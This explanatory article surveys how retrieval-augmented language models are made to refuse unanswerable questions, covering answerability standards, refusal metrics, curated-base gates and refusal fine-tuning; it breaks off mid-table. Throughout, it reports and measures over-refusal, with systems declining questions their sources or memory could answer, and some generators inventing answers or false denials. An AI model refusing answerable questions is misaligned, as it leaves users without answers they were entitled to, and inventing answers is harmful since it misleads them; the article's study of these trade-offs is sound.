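# Refusing to answer unanswerable questions in retrieval-augmented language models: curated knowledge bases and fine-tuned refusal

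## What makes a question unanswerable for a retrieval system

A large language model answers questions using information stored during training in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Its training data ends at a certain date and usually doesn't include a company's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply the missing information by searching a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and giving them to a language model along with the question. The model that reads the passages and writes the response is called the generator. Its parametric knowledge is the information it can produce from its weights without any passage.

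A refusal, which many papers call abstention, is a response saying that the system lacks the knowledge to answer. Generators often answer instead of refusing when the passages do not contain the answer. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told twelve generators to reply "unanswerable" whenever the passages lacked the answer. The generators still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions whose passages lacked the answer, and they refused up to 29.7% of the questions whose passages contained it.

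System builders have two main ways to make a system refuse questions. They can restrict it to a curated knowledge base, whose contents people have selected and checked, and add a gate that blocks answers when the evidence looks weak. Or they can fine-tune the generator, training it further on examples until it refuses without a gate. Both approaches require deciding which questions the system should refuse, and that depends on where in the system an answer can be missing.

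### From the question to the response

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested RAG systems on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. In one, a player asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the systems search a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025, and the wiki didn't document copper horse armor until July of that year.

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits every document into chunks, as Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*. Thakur and colleagues, for example, cut 2,642 wiki pages into 11,612 chunks of about 1,500 characters. Chunk size is a compromise, since very small chunks leave some questions without an answer and very long ones bring in noise. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers,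 so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

When the question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system looks for the k chunks with the closest vectors. Thakur and colleagues set k to five and combine this search with an ordinary keyword search. Some systems have a language model rewrite the question before the search, or a second model reorder the chunks by relevance afterwards. The system then puts the chunks into the generator's prompt, together with the question and some instructions, and the generator writes its response.

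For the copper armor question, the search returns passages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, with no signal that the answer is missing. A web cache reports a miss when a page is absent, as Chen, Hua and Xiao point out, but a semantic search always returns its k passages, even if the answer is not in its index. Whether the system refuses therefore depends on the generator. Google's Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore provide 0 points.

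A missing page is only one way to lose an answer. Barnett and colleagues drew up a list from three systems, for research, teaching and biomedicine, and four of its entries matter here:

- The collection does not contain the answer.
- The collection contains it, but in a chunk that ranks too low for the search to return. In *DeclineCraft*, the search found the target chunk for only 91.0% of the questions that the wiki does answer.
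- The search finds the right chunk, and the system then drops it to keep the prompt within a length limit.
- The answer is in the prompt and the generator fails to extract it, typically because other passages add noise or contradict it.

Retrieving more chunks can bring low-ranked answers into the prompt, but in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), response quality peaked at a moderate number of chunks and then declined, even though the answer reached the prompt more often. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish failing to retrieve the answer from failing to use it. This matters for refusal, which is the best response the passages allow if the answer never reached the prompt, but otherwise withholds an answer the system had retrieved.

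Whether a question is unanswerable therefore depends on the body of text used to answer it. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) examines 800 questions that datasets mark as unanswerable. One question is when season 2 of the television series *This Is Us* comes out on DVD. The Wikipedia article that the dataset pairs with the question does not give the date, but other pages on the web give it as 11 September 2018.

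### The four knowledge states

A generator may also be able to answer a question when its passages lack the answer. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts questions by two tests. A question lies within parametric knowledge if the generator's response, given no passages, is correct when checked against a reference answer. It lies within retrieved knowledge if at least one retrieved passage contains the reference answer. Combining the tests gives four states, which *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) calls known-gold (the question passes both tests), known-noisy (only the parametric test), unknown-gold (only the retrieval test) and unknown-noisy (neither).

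A model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, so Sun and colleagues sample several answers without passages and count the question as known if the share of correct answers exceeds a threshold. To judge the passages, they ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the text contains or directly implies the answer. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) separates knowledge that a model produces under every tested wording from knowledge it produces only under some, so rephrasing a question can change whether it counts as known.

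The answer to a question may be available from the model, the retrieved passages, both or neither, and all four cases are common. Sun and colleagues sorted 11,313 TriviaQA questions by whether Meta's open model Llama 3 8B could answer on its own and whether the three Wikipedia passages supplied with each question contained the answer. The answer was available from both for 3,229 questions, only from the passages for 3,387, only from the model for 1,721, and from neither for 2,976.

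### Two standards of answerability

The 1,721 questions that only the model could answer are disputed. The documents-only standard counts a question as answerable only if the retrieved passages support an answer. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, adopt this standard because they want every claim to rest on a document that the response cites, and a claim from memory has no such document. Formally, they require that some subset of the retrieved documents entails at least one claim in the reference answer, so a question that the documents answer only in part still counts as answerable. They concede that in many applications people expect the model to use its parametric knowledge.

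Under the combined-knowledge standard, a question is answerable if either the passages or the model's parametric knowledge supports the answer. Sun and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that the documents-only standard wrongly classifies some questions as outside the system's knowledge even though the model can answer them.

*Controlling Risk of Retrieval-augmented Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question of who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. Suppose the search returns only passages about Alfred Nobel's will, but the generator produces the answer "Wilhelm Röntgen" from its training. Under the documents-only standard, the system should refuse, and "Röntgen" is an error even though it is true. Under the combined-knowledge standard, "Röntgen" is the right response, and refusing would be an over-refusal, meaning the refusal of a question the system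 could have answered correctly.

| Knowledge state | Model knows the answer | Passages hold the answer | Documents-only standard | Combined-knowledge standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-gold | yes | yes | answer | answer |
| Known-noisy | yes | no | refuse | answer |
| Unknown-gold | no | yes | answer | answer |
| Unknown-noisy | no | no | refuse | refuse |

The choice of standard changes how many questions count as unanswerable. In the TriviaQA count for Llama 3 8B, 4,697 questions (41.5%) are unanswerable under the documents-only standard and 2,976 (26.3%) under the combined-knowledge standard. The documents-only count is the same whichever model reads the passages, but the combined-knowledge count was higher, at 3,588, for the older Llama 2 7B, which knew fewer of the answers.

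A test on the combined-knowledge standard can thus go out of date as models learn more, and its makers must show that the models don't already know the answers. Thakur and colleagues built their unanswerable questions from wiki pages created after their collection's cut-off date, then asked every model the questions without giving it any passages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%. Because its training data ends before any of the new pages appeared, Thakur and colleagues attribute its correct answers to guesses based on older game rules.

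### Why a passage on the right subject may not be enough

Both standards require judging whether passages support an answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a question as having sufficient context if and only if it has a plausible answer given the information in the retrieved text.

The definition deliberately leaves out the correct answer, because a system in use has no correct answer to check against. A context can therefore be sufficient but wrong. If an outdated passage names a company's previous chief executive as the current one, it is sufficient to answer the question of who runs the company, but the answer is false. The test in *Divide-Then-Align* looks for the reference answer, so it would class the same passage as not containing the answer.

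Retrieved text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is not enough to answer a question. Joren and colleagues give the example of a passage that says Bob's mother was born in New York, which does not establish where Bob was born. The passage would be sufficient if it added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Likewise, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Another sentence saying that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would resolve the ambiguity.

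Search methods rank passages largely by similarity to the question, and a passage can be very similar without containing the needed fact. Chen, Hua and Xiao use the example of asking when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director, a second gives his year of birth, 1969, and a third records an award that the film won in 2019. The first two passages together answer the question. If the third replaces the second, the text is still about *Parasite* but no longer contains the year of birth. Researchers call a passage that is on the right subject but lacks the answer a hard negative.

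The same researchers measured how well word overlap detects the gap on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions people wrote to fit each passage. The share of a question's words that appear in the passage distinguished answerable questions from unrelated ones with 99.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when the unanswerable questions were the ones written to fit the passage, compared with 50% for guessing.

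The opposite error is to call a context insufficient because it lacks the document that a dataset's makers marked as the source. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, describe a question about why glucose meters detect glucose and not other sugars. The answer is that the meter relies on an enzyme specific to glucose. The search missed the marked document but returned another that gave the same explanation word for word. A grader who looks only for the marked document would approve a refusal here, even though the retrieved text answers the question.

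Contexts that lack a marked document often still contain the answer. A language model used as a judge found the answer in 28% of these contexts with the weakest of the four search methods tested and in 72% with the strongest. Results from other judges differed in the exact size of the effect but showed the same trend. A test that relies on such marks therefore rewards needless refusals, and does so more often as search improves.

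### Questions that call for a different response

A retrieval system may need to withhold a direct answer for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) lists six kinds of unanswerable request, and only the "out-of-database" kind is simply a gap in the knowledge base. If a question is ambiguous, such as "Is a pet allowed?" with no place named, the system should ask for clarification. It should refuse a harmful request for safety reasons, even if the passages would answer it. If a question has a false premise, the system should correct the premise. *CREPE* (2022), which found false premises in 25% of questions from online forums, treats the correction as an answer. A system can easily mistake an unverified premise for a false one. Qwen3 did this when it replied that copper horse armor does not exist,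 although the wiki only lacked information about whether it was in the game. Thakur and colleagues do not count such a denial as a correct refusal.

### Measuring refusal

Once a test has labelled each question answerable or unanswerable, and each response a correct answer, a wrong answer or a refusal, four ratios describe the system:

- **Coverage** = questions answered ÷ all questions.
- **Risk** = wrong answers ÷ answers given.
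- **Over-refusal rate** = answerable questions refused ÷ all answerable questions.
- **Correct refusal rate** = unanswerable questions refused ÷ all unanswerable questions.

The last is called the "proper refusal rate" in Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, "abstain recall" in *Divide-Then-Align* and the Correct Abstention Rate in *DeclineCraft*. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call it "carefulness", but they label a question unanswerable whenever the system answers it wrongly, so they also count questions where the generator misread a good passage.

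In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, 70 are answerable and 30 are unanswerable. A system answers 63 of the answerable questions, 60 correctly and 3 wrongly, and refuses the other 7. It refuses 18 of the unanswerable questions and answers the other 12, all wrongly. It answers 75 questions in total, so coverage is 75%. Fifteen of those answers are wrong, so the risk is 15/75, or 20%. The over-refusal rate is 7/70, or 10%, and the correct refusal rate is 18/30, or 60%.

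We can compare the original system with one that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing. We assume that the system that refuses nothing correctly answers 6 of the 7 answerable questions that the original system refused.

| System | Correct answers | Coverage | Risk | Over-refusal rate | Correct refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses some questions | 60 | 75% | 20% | 10% | 60% |
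| Refuses everything | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses nothing | 66 | 100% | 34% | 0% | 0% |

The system that refuses everything never gives a wrong answer and catches every unanswerable question, but it is useless. (Strictly, its risk is 0 divided by 0, which the table treats as zero.) A low risk means little without the coverage, as does a high correct refusal rate without the over-refusal rate.

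Real generators differ widely on this trade-off. In *DeclineCraft*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, refused 87.7% of the unanswerable questions but attempted only 78.7% of the answerable ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini attempted 99.6% of the answerable questions but refused only 33.0% of the unanswerable ones. Some of Gemini's refusals of answerable questions may have been reasonable, because Thakur and colleagues call a question answerable if the wiki answers it, and for 9% of these questions the search did not retrieve the target chunk.

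Risk also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If only 10 of the 100 invented questions were unanswerable, and the system treated each kind as before, its risk would drop from 20% to about 9%. Risk figures from tests with different shares are therefore not comparable.

The measured refusal rates also depend on the standard of answerability. Suppose that the labels in the invented test follow the documents-only standard, and that without the documents, the generator could have correctly answered 5 of the 18 unanswerable questions it refused. Under the combined-knowledge standard, those 5 count as answerable, so the test has 75 answerable questions and 25 unanswerable ones. With the same responses, the over-refusal rate rises from 10% to 16% (12 of 75) and the correct refusal rate falls from 60% to 52% (13 of 25).

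## Answering only from a curated knowledge base

Restricting a system to a curated knowledge base applies the documents-only standard to a collection that people can read and correct. *Learn to Refuse* (Cao, 2023) describes an early example, L2R, which Cao presented at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2024. The results are mainly of historical interest because the experiments used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which newer models have long since surpassed. The design is still worth studying because it is simple enough to check by hand, and a tax system from 2026 uses a very similar gate.

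### Filling the base

L2R's knowledge base starts empty. Cao treats the generator as a language processor with no knowledge of its own. Each entry is a sentence stating one fact, stored with a confidence value between 0 and 1. Facts that a person has verified get a confidence of 1.

Because writing entries by hand takes a lot of work, Cao adds a method called automatic knowledge enrichment, in which a language model produces the entries in three steps:

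1. The model writes factual questions, using a few seed questions as examples.
2. It answers each question and states how confident it is in the answer.
3. It turns each question and answer into a single sentence, which goes into the base with that confidence value.

Nobody checks these sentences. One entry, "91 is not a prime number", has a confidence of 1.0. Another, "The city that is cloudy literally all the time is Lima, Peru", has 0.9, although no city is cloudy all the time. Automatic enrichment therefore brings back some of the parametric knowledge that L2R is supposed to exclude. Cao argues that this doesn't break the rule, because the model writes the entries before any user asks a question. People can also inspect and edit the entries, which they can't do with knowledge stored in weights.

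### The gate

When a question arrives, L2R retrieves the four entries whose vectors are closest to the question's. It divides each entry's distance from the question by the entry's confidence, and allows an answer only if the smallest result is below a threshold, which Cao sets to 0.75:

smallest value of (distance ÷ confidence) < 0.75

Dividing distance by confidence treats a doubtful entry as further away. An entry at distance 0.6 passes if its confidence is 1, since 0.6 ÷ 1 = 0.6. If its confidence is 0.7, it fails, since 0.6 ÷ 0.7 is about 0.86, and it would have to lie within 0.525 of the question to pass. One passing entry is enough, so the gate can't detect when a second necessary fact is missing.

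Cao calls this a hard refusal because a computed score and a threshold force it, regardless of what the generator would output. In a soft refusal, the generator declines because its prompt allows or asks for it. L2R's prompt instructs the generator three times to answer only from the retrieved entries, then asks for the evidence, the reasoning, a true-or-false judgment of whether the entries allow an answer, and the answer. L2R answers only if the question passes both the score check and the generator's judgment. Neither check needs the generator's weights, so L2R can use a closed model such as GPT-3.5.

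Cao demonstrates the system with a knowledge base of three facts, each with a confidence of 1: Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa*, the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C., and DeepMind was founded in 2010. L2R correctly answers who painted the *Mona Lisa* and what the US capital is, but refuses to answer where Leonardo was born, what China's capital is, or when OpenAI was founded. It also makes the small inference from the stored date needed to reject the suggestion that DeepMind was founded in 2018. When asked what happened in 2010, it answers that DeepMind was founded.

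Another example is a multiple-choice question about what only human beings can do. The closest entry in the knowledge base is a claim that only humans engage in complex abstract thinking and create art. The generator classified the question as answerable and chose the option about art, which was wrong. But the entry had a distance of 0.646 and a confidence of only 0.7, which gives a score of 0.92, so the gate blocked the answer.

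The other question is what the letters in "NIKE" originally stood for. According to the closest entry, they stood for the Greek goddess of victory. The generator chose the option that they did not stand for anything, which is correct but does not follow from the entry. It may have eliminated the other options or used its parametric knowledge. Either way, instructing the generator to rely only on the knowledge base did not ensure that the base supported its answer.

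### Counting the correct answers

Cao's main test uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to show whether models repeat common falsehoods. In the version used here, each question has several options, one of which is correct. Cao reports accuracy on only the questions answered, which equals 100% minus the risk. Multiplying this accuracy by the number of questions answered gives the number of correct answers.

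| System | Answered | Accuracy | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 817 | 46.6% | 381 | 436 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia passages | 817 | 53.7% | 439 | 378 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia passages and soft refusal | 530 | 55.1% | 292 | 238 | 287 |
| L2R | 654 | 65.1% | 426 | 228 | 163 |
| L2R without hard refusal | 778 | 62.2% | 484 | 294 | 39 |
| L2R without soft refusal | 668 | 63.8% | 426 | 242 | 149 |

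L2R gave 45 more correct answers than GPT-3.5 alone, even though it refused 163 questions. Refusing a question can't produce a correct answer, so this gain must come from the knowledge base entries or the prompt. GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia passages gave 13 more correct answers than L2R, but also 150 more wrong ones. L2R is the better choice unless losing a correct answer is more than eleven times as bad as giving a wrong one.

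However, the comparison favors L2R, because Cao built its knowledge base from the test questions. GPT-3.5 wrote one entry for each of the 817 questions, without seeing the correct answers or the options. A real knowledge base could not have an entry about every question. The test also included no subjects missing from the base, so it provides little evidence of how L2R treats them.

The last two rows of the table show what each kind of refusal contributed. Without the gate, L2R answered 124 more questions. If its other answers stayed the same, 58 of these were right and 66 wrong, so the gate blocked almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. Soft refusal stopped only 14 answers that the gate had let through, but removing it left the number of correct answers at 426, which suggests that all 14 were wrong. Dropping the step-by-step reasoning helped more than either kind of refusal. That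 version answered 661 questions and got 452 right.

Results were worse in medicine. GPT-3.5 alone correctly answered 652 (51.2%) of the 1,273 medical exam questions in MedQA. L2R answered only 451 and got 238 (52.8%) of those right. If GPT-3.5 had refused questions at random until 451 remained, it would have got about 231 right, so L2R's refusals did little to separate questions it could answer from those it could not.

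Cao attributes the poor result to the limited medical knowledge of GPT-3.5, which supplied the entries. Adding sentences from medical textbooks raised the number of answers to 776 and correct answers to 413, still far below 652. (These counts come from the paper's tables; its text gives different sizes for both improvements.) On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, L2R was also more accurate than GPT-3.5 (75.6% against 69.8%) but gave fewer correct answers (705 against 852).

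Cao also tested L2R with a knowledge base of correct answers from TruthfulQA, each with a confidence of 1. With a quarter of the answers in the base, about 204, L2R answered 178 questions, 166 of them correctly. This is a better test of whether the gate refuses questions the base doesn't cover, and L2R did fairly well. With all 817 answers in the base, L2R answered 613 questions correctly and 45 wrongly, and refused 159. GPT-3.5 with the same knowledge and no refusal answered 690 correctly and 127 wrongly.

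All 159 of those questions had answers in the knowledge base, so the over-refusal rate is 19%. Cao blames the search, which compares a question with a statement of its answer. The two may be worded so differently that the right entry falls outside the threshold.

### Similarity is not sufficiency

The gate can also make the opposite mistake and let through a question the knowledge base cannot answer, because a hard negative may fall within the threshold. For example, if the three-fact base also included the location of OpenAI's headquarters, the question of when OpenAI was founded could pass the gate. Only the generator could then refuse to answer.

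This problem gets worse as the knowledge base grows. If every entry has a confidence of 1, the gate's decision depends only on the closest entry. Adding entries can shorten the distance between a question and its closest entry but can't lengthen it. With a fixed threshold, a growing base therefore lets through more questions, whether or not the new entries answer them. Cao tested bases with hundreds of entries and says that performance with millions is uncertain. Cao advises plotting refusals and accuracy for a range of thresholds and choosing one in the middle, but this threshold may need adjusting as the base grows.

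Better search does not necessarily help the generator refuse correctly. Thakur and colleagues found that adding both query rewriting and reranking lowered the correct refusal rate of all 12 models they tested. Across 40 configurations, the average correct refusal rate rose from 17.1% without passages to 56.4% with one search, but fell to 46.4% when the models could search repeatedly. This may be because a missing answer is harder to notice among more passages on the right subject.

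Chen, Hua and Xiao therefore built a gate, called RINSE, that tries to judge sufficiency directly. It combines three scores:

- **Coverage.** RINSE cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and checks how well the passages match each piece. A question about a director's birth year gets a low score if the passages name the director but say nothing about a birth.
- **Answer span.** A small model trained to find answers in text looks for a phrase that it prefers to the option "no answer".
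- **Joint reading.** A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question and up to five passages together. RINSE compares the model's internal state with the states that sufficient and insufficient passages produced in training.

RINSE corrects each of its three scores for the number of passages, puts them on a common scale and adds them with equal weight. To test it, the researchers paired sufficient evidence with similar but insufficient evidence and counted how often each method scored the sufficient evidence higher, which guessing would do 50% of the time. RINSE averaged 83.7% over six datasets, compared with 72.1% for the best method that scores relevance alone and 78.4% for GPT-6 Luna, a large OpenAI model that was asked directly whether the passages were sufficient.

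None of the three scores works everywhere. On a set of invented news stories, the answer-span score was close to chance, at 50.8%, because the articles still contained plausible answers after the researchers removed the needed fact. Removing any one score lowered the overall average.

Ranking two pieces of evidence is easier than deciding whether to answer a single question. Placing RINSE in front of twelve generators reduced the average share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%. It also caused a moderate drop in the share of sufficient cases they answered, from 86.1% to 78.3%. RINSE thus prevented some unsupported answers, but the generators still answered about half of the insufficient cases. RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds per question and runs before the generator, so the system spends no time generating answers that RINSE blocks.

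### Knowledge graphs

Cao structured L2R's knowledge base so that people could trace each answer to a single fact. A knowledge graph is even more structured, storing people, places and other entities as points and the relations between them as labelled links. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a graph makes models better at refusing.

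Their system uses GraphRAG, a method in which a language model extracts entities and relations from documents, groups the closely linked ones and summarizes each group. For each question, the researchers built a new graph from the five documents retrieved. In the refusal test, none of those documents contained the answer. They compared four versions of GraphRAG with a baseline that gave the generator the documents as ordinary text.

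Three of the four versions refused less often than the baseline. The version with GraphRAG's default prompt did worst with GPT-4o mini, refusing 12.66% of the questions. The fourth version's prompt instructed the generator to use only the external documents and to refuse if they were insufficient. It refused more often than the baseline, declining 42.66% of the questions with GPT-4o mini and 33% with GPT-3.5.

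That version changed both the prompt and the format, so its success doesn't show that graphs help. Amamou and colleagues did not try the same prompt with plain documents. The version that adapted the baseline's prompt to the graph is a fairer test of structure, and it refused less often than the baseline. A graph may make related facts easier to find, but it doesn't show the generator which facts are missing.

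A system restricted to its knowledge base depends on the people who check that base. The same study ran a separate test with false statements in the documents. GPT-4o mini answered 71% of questions correctly in the plain baseline, but none when it had the graph and the prompt that limited it to external knowledge.

### Testing refusal on a particular base

A team with its own knowledge base needs test questions that the base can't answer, and public datasets don't supply them. General questions are too easy. A system for company documents will refuse most of them simply because its search finds nothing relevant. Peng and colleagues developed UAEval4RAG, a program that generates unanswerable requests for any knowledge base.

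For requests that are simply missing from the base, the program works as follows:

1. A language model extracts key phrases from the base, such as "Disney".
2. The program collects recent news articles about those phrases.
3. The language model writes a question and answer from each article.
4. The program retrieves the six most similar chunks from the original base and asks a model to answer the question from them.
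5. If that answer does not match the one from the news, the program keeps the question as unanswerable.

Step 4 can miss an answer that ranks seventh or lower in the search, so some of these questions may be answerable. For the other five categories of request, such as those with false premises or too little detail, a model writes a request from a randomly chosen chunk and explains why it fits the category. A second prompt checks the result. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two datasets and judged that 92% fitted their category.

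Peng and colleagues tested 27 combinations of embedding models, search methods, rerankers and query rewriting. None of the three best combinations for TriviaQA, a set of fairly simple factual questions, was among the three best for MuSiQue, whose questions need several facts. A team therefore can't rely on results from someone else's knowledge base.

The prompt's wording mattered more than most of these components. The table shows the share of answerable questions the system answered correctly and the share of unanswerable requests that received an acceptable response, such as a refusal or a request for clarification.

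| Prompt | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: acceptable | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.0% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| Explains how to handle each kind of faulty request | 88.4% | 84.3% | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| Allows only answers from the passages | 74.8% | 83.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% |

The prompt that explains each kind of request improved refusal on both datasets and only slightly reduced correct answers. The strictest prompt, which resembles L2R's, reduced them much more, and with it the system attempted only 25% of the answerable questions on MuSiQue. Peng and colleagues combine the two measures into a joint score, weighting correctness at 0.7 and acceptable responses at 0.3. With these weights, the three prompts score 52.8, 56.5 and 37.6 on MuSiQue. The paper prints higher scores for the first two, but they don't follow from the formula. The strict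 prompt would outscore the explanatory one only if acceptable responses counted almost 13 times as much as correct answers.

Questions that the knowledge base didn't cover were among the easiest kinds to handle. On TriviaQA, the three models tested gave acceptable responses to between 77% and 95% of them, but to only 17% to 34% of requests with too little detail. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better. The high scores may also reflect how the program makes these questions. A question about a recent news event is often unlike anything in an older base, so the search may return few hard negatives.

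### Expert-curated systems in medicine and tax

The clearest evidence that the choice of source affects refusal comes from a study of chatbots that answer questions about cancer. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) built chatbots that answer from the public website of Japan's National Cancer Center, which medical professionals write and review. They compared these with chatbots that used Google results and with models that had no retrieval. They gave all of them the same instruction to admit when they did not know.

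The researchers asked 62 questions in Japanese, half of which the website covered. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained invented names, unsupported claims or errors that could cause medical harm.

| Source and model | Covered questions answered | Uncovered questions answered | Hallucinations, covered | Hallucinations, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer center, GPT-4 | 22 of 31 | 0 of 31 | 0 | 0 |
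| Cancer center, GPT-3.5 | 30 of 31 | 0 of 31 | 2 | 0 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 of 31 | 16 of 31 | 2 | 6 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 of 31 | 22 of 31 | 3 | 11 |

Both chatbots that used the curated website refused every question the site didn't cover, even without a gate. With the same models and instruction, the versions that used Google answered more than half of these questions, and between a third and a half of those answers contained hallucinations. The models without retrieval answered every question and hallucinated in about 40% of their responses.

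It also led to some needless refusals. GPT-4 refused 9 of the 31 covered questions, an over-refusal rate of 29%, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5. The test may also have made correct refusal easier than it would be in practice. The researchers wrote the covered questions from the website's own text but took the uncovered ones from a public question forum, such as which mushroom works best against cancer. The forum questions probably resemble the website's pages less than hard negatives would.

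*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) applies a gate much like L2R's to tax questions. The system searches 298 official documents from the US Internal Revenue Service and the tax authorities of California and New York, split into 10,491 chunks. It refuses if the similarity of the best chunk falls below a threshold. If the question passes, the generator must cite a document and page for every paragraph. A program checks that the citations are present and correctly formatted, and the system refuses if repeated attempts fail this check.

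Shanivendra reports that, on 55 questions, 88.0% of refusals were correct and 1.8% of claims lacked evidence. The paper does not give the number of refusals or the share of answerable questions the system answered, so its over-refusal rate is unknown. A system could achieve similar figures by answering only a few easy questions.

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about drugs from a fixed list of primary sources. One example question was how strongly the heart drug amiodarone acts on the protein EGFR. The source database, ChEMBL, had no record for that pair. DrugClaw replied that it did not know, while the strongest competing tool-using system invented a plausible measurement. A single example can't establish how often this happens. Each answer cost about 1.2 to 2.5 US cents with GPT-5 mini, so a curated system can be cheap to run even if building its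 sources is not.

### The work of curation

The medical and tax systems reuse documents that public institutions already write and update. A team without such a source has to do that work itself. Cao acknowledges that filling L2R's base by hand may take significant effort but doesn't measure it. If checking each entry took five minutes, for example, a base of one million entries would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 45 years of full-time work for one person. Automatic enrichment removes most of this labor, along with the checking that makes a curated base valuable.

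Rewriting documents as entries can also lose information. In *Creating Online Interactive Case-Based Learning Experiences From Educational Case Reports*, a language model turned medical case reports into scripts, then answered trainees' questions about the cases from those scripts. It declined 28 of 210 questions, and 24 of these refusals were correct. The other four concerned test results that were in the original reports but missing from the scripts, and the researchers had to add these results by hand. The model also added information that was not in the scripts in 26 of its 182 answers, although the researchers considered all the additions medically plausible or appropriate.

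Curators must also anticipate what people will ask. *Patients' and healthcare professionals' experiences with implementing the Rosa chatbot* reports on Rosa, a chatbot for genetic testing that matches questions to prewritten answers. Healthy people at risk of breast or ovarian cancer tried it first, and 88.7% of its responses to them were correct. A broader group of patients then used it during genetic testing and asked more about prognosis, treatment and surgery, which it was not designed to cover. Accuracy fell to 80.1%. Rosa replied that it did not understand 152 of their 1,140 questions, but it gave mismatched answers to another 74 instead of refusing.

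A refusal that is correct under the documents-only standard can still withhold an answer that the model could have given from memory. *MuninAI* (2026) tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen family on questions about research papers, with and without five retrieved abstracts. With the abstracts, the refusal rate rose from 22.6% to 74.9% for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8. When the search missed the relevant paper, the models treated the abstracts as their only source of information and stopped trying to answer from memory. Both scored lower with retrieval than without it because they refused some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

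## Supervised fine-tuning on refusal examples

A gate leaves the generator unchanged, so the model still tends to answer any question that passes the gate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the generator by continuing its training on example inputs, each paired with a response to imitate. To teach refusal, developers make "I don't know" the target response in some of the examples.

For a retrieval system, each training input has the same parts as a real prompt. The table shows two invented examples for a bank's chatbot.

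| Part | Example with an answer | Example with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer only from the sources and name the one you use. If they do not contain the answer, reply "I don't know." | Answer only from the sources and name the one you use. If they do not contain the answer, reply "I don't know." |
| Source 1 | Customers who repay a fixed-rate mortgage in its first three years pay a charge of 1% of the outstanding balance. | The bank offers fixed-rate mortgages with terms of 10 to 30 years. |
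| Source 2 | Customers can make mortgage payments online or at any branch. | Customers can make mortgage payments online or at any branch. |
| Question | What does it cost to pay off my fixed-rate mortgage after two years? | What does it cost to pay off my fixed-rate mortgage after two years? |
| Target response | It costs 1% of the outstanding balance (Source 1). | I don't know. |

Training adjusts the weights to make each target more probable. It works through the target one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and minimizes the average

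loss = −(1/T) × [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(t_T)]

where T is the number of tokens in the target and P(tᵢ) is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the input and the earlier tokens of the target. If a refusal were a single token with a probability of 5%, its loss would be 3.0. Raising the probability to 80% would reduce the loss to 0.22.

The calculation is the same for answers and refusals, so what the model learns depends on which examples have a refusal as their target. Developers choose these examples in two main ways.

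### Labelling by what the model knows

One way is to test the model first and assign refusals to the questions it gets wrong. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, did this with three models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. They tried two kinds of target:

- **Padding.** Every target contains the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model originally got the question right and "I am unsure" if it did not. In use, the system gets an answer from the model and then asks whether it is sure.
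- **Replacement.** If the model got the question wrong, one of 16 phrases such as "The answer is unknown" replaces the correct answer.

R-Tuning has no retrieval step, although some of its datasets include a passage with each question. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that one of the models, LLaMA-7B, refused. The prompts for the original model and the version with ordinary fine-tuning also allowed refusal.

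| Unanswerable questions | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Padding | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
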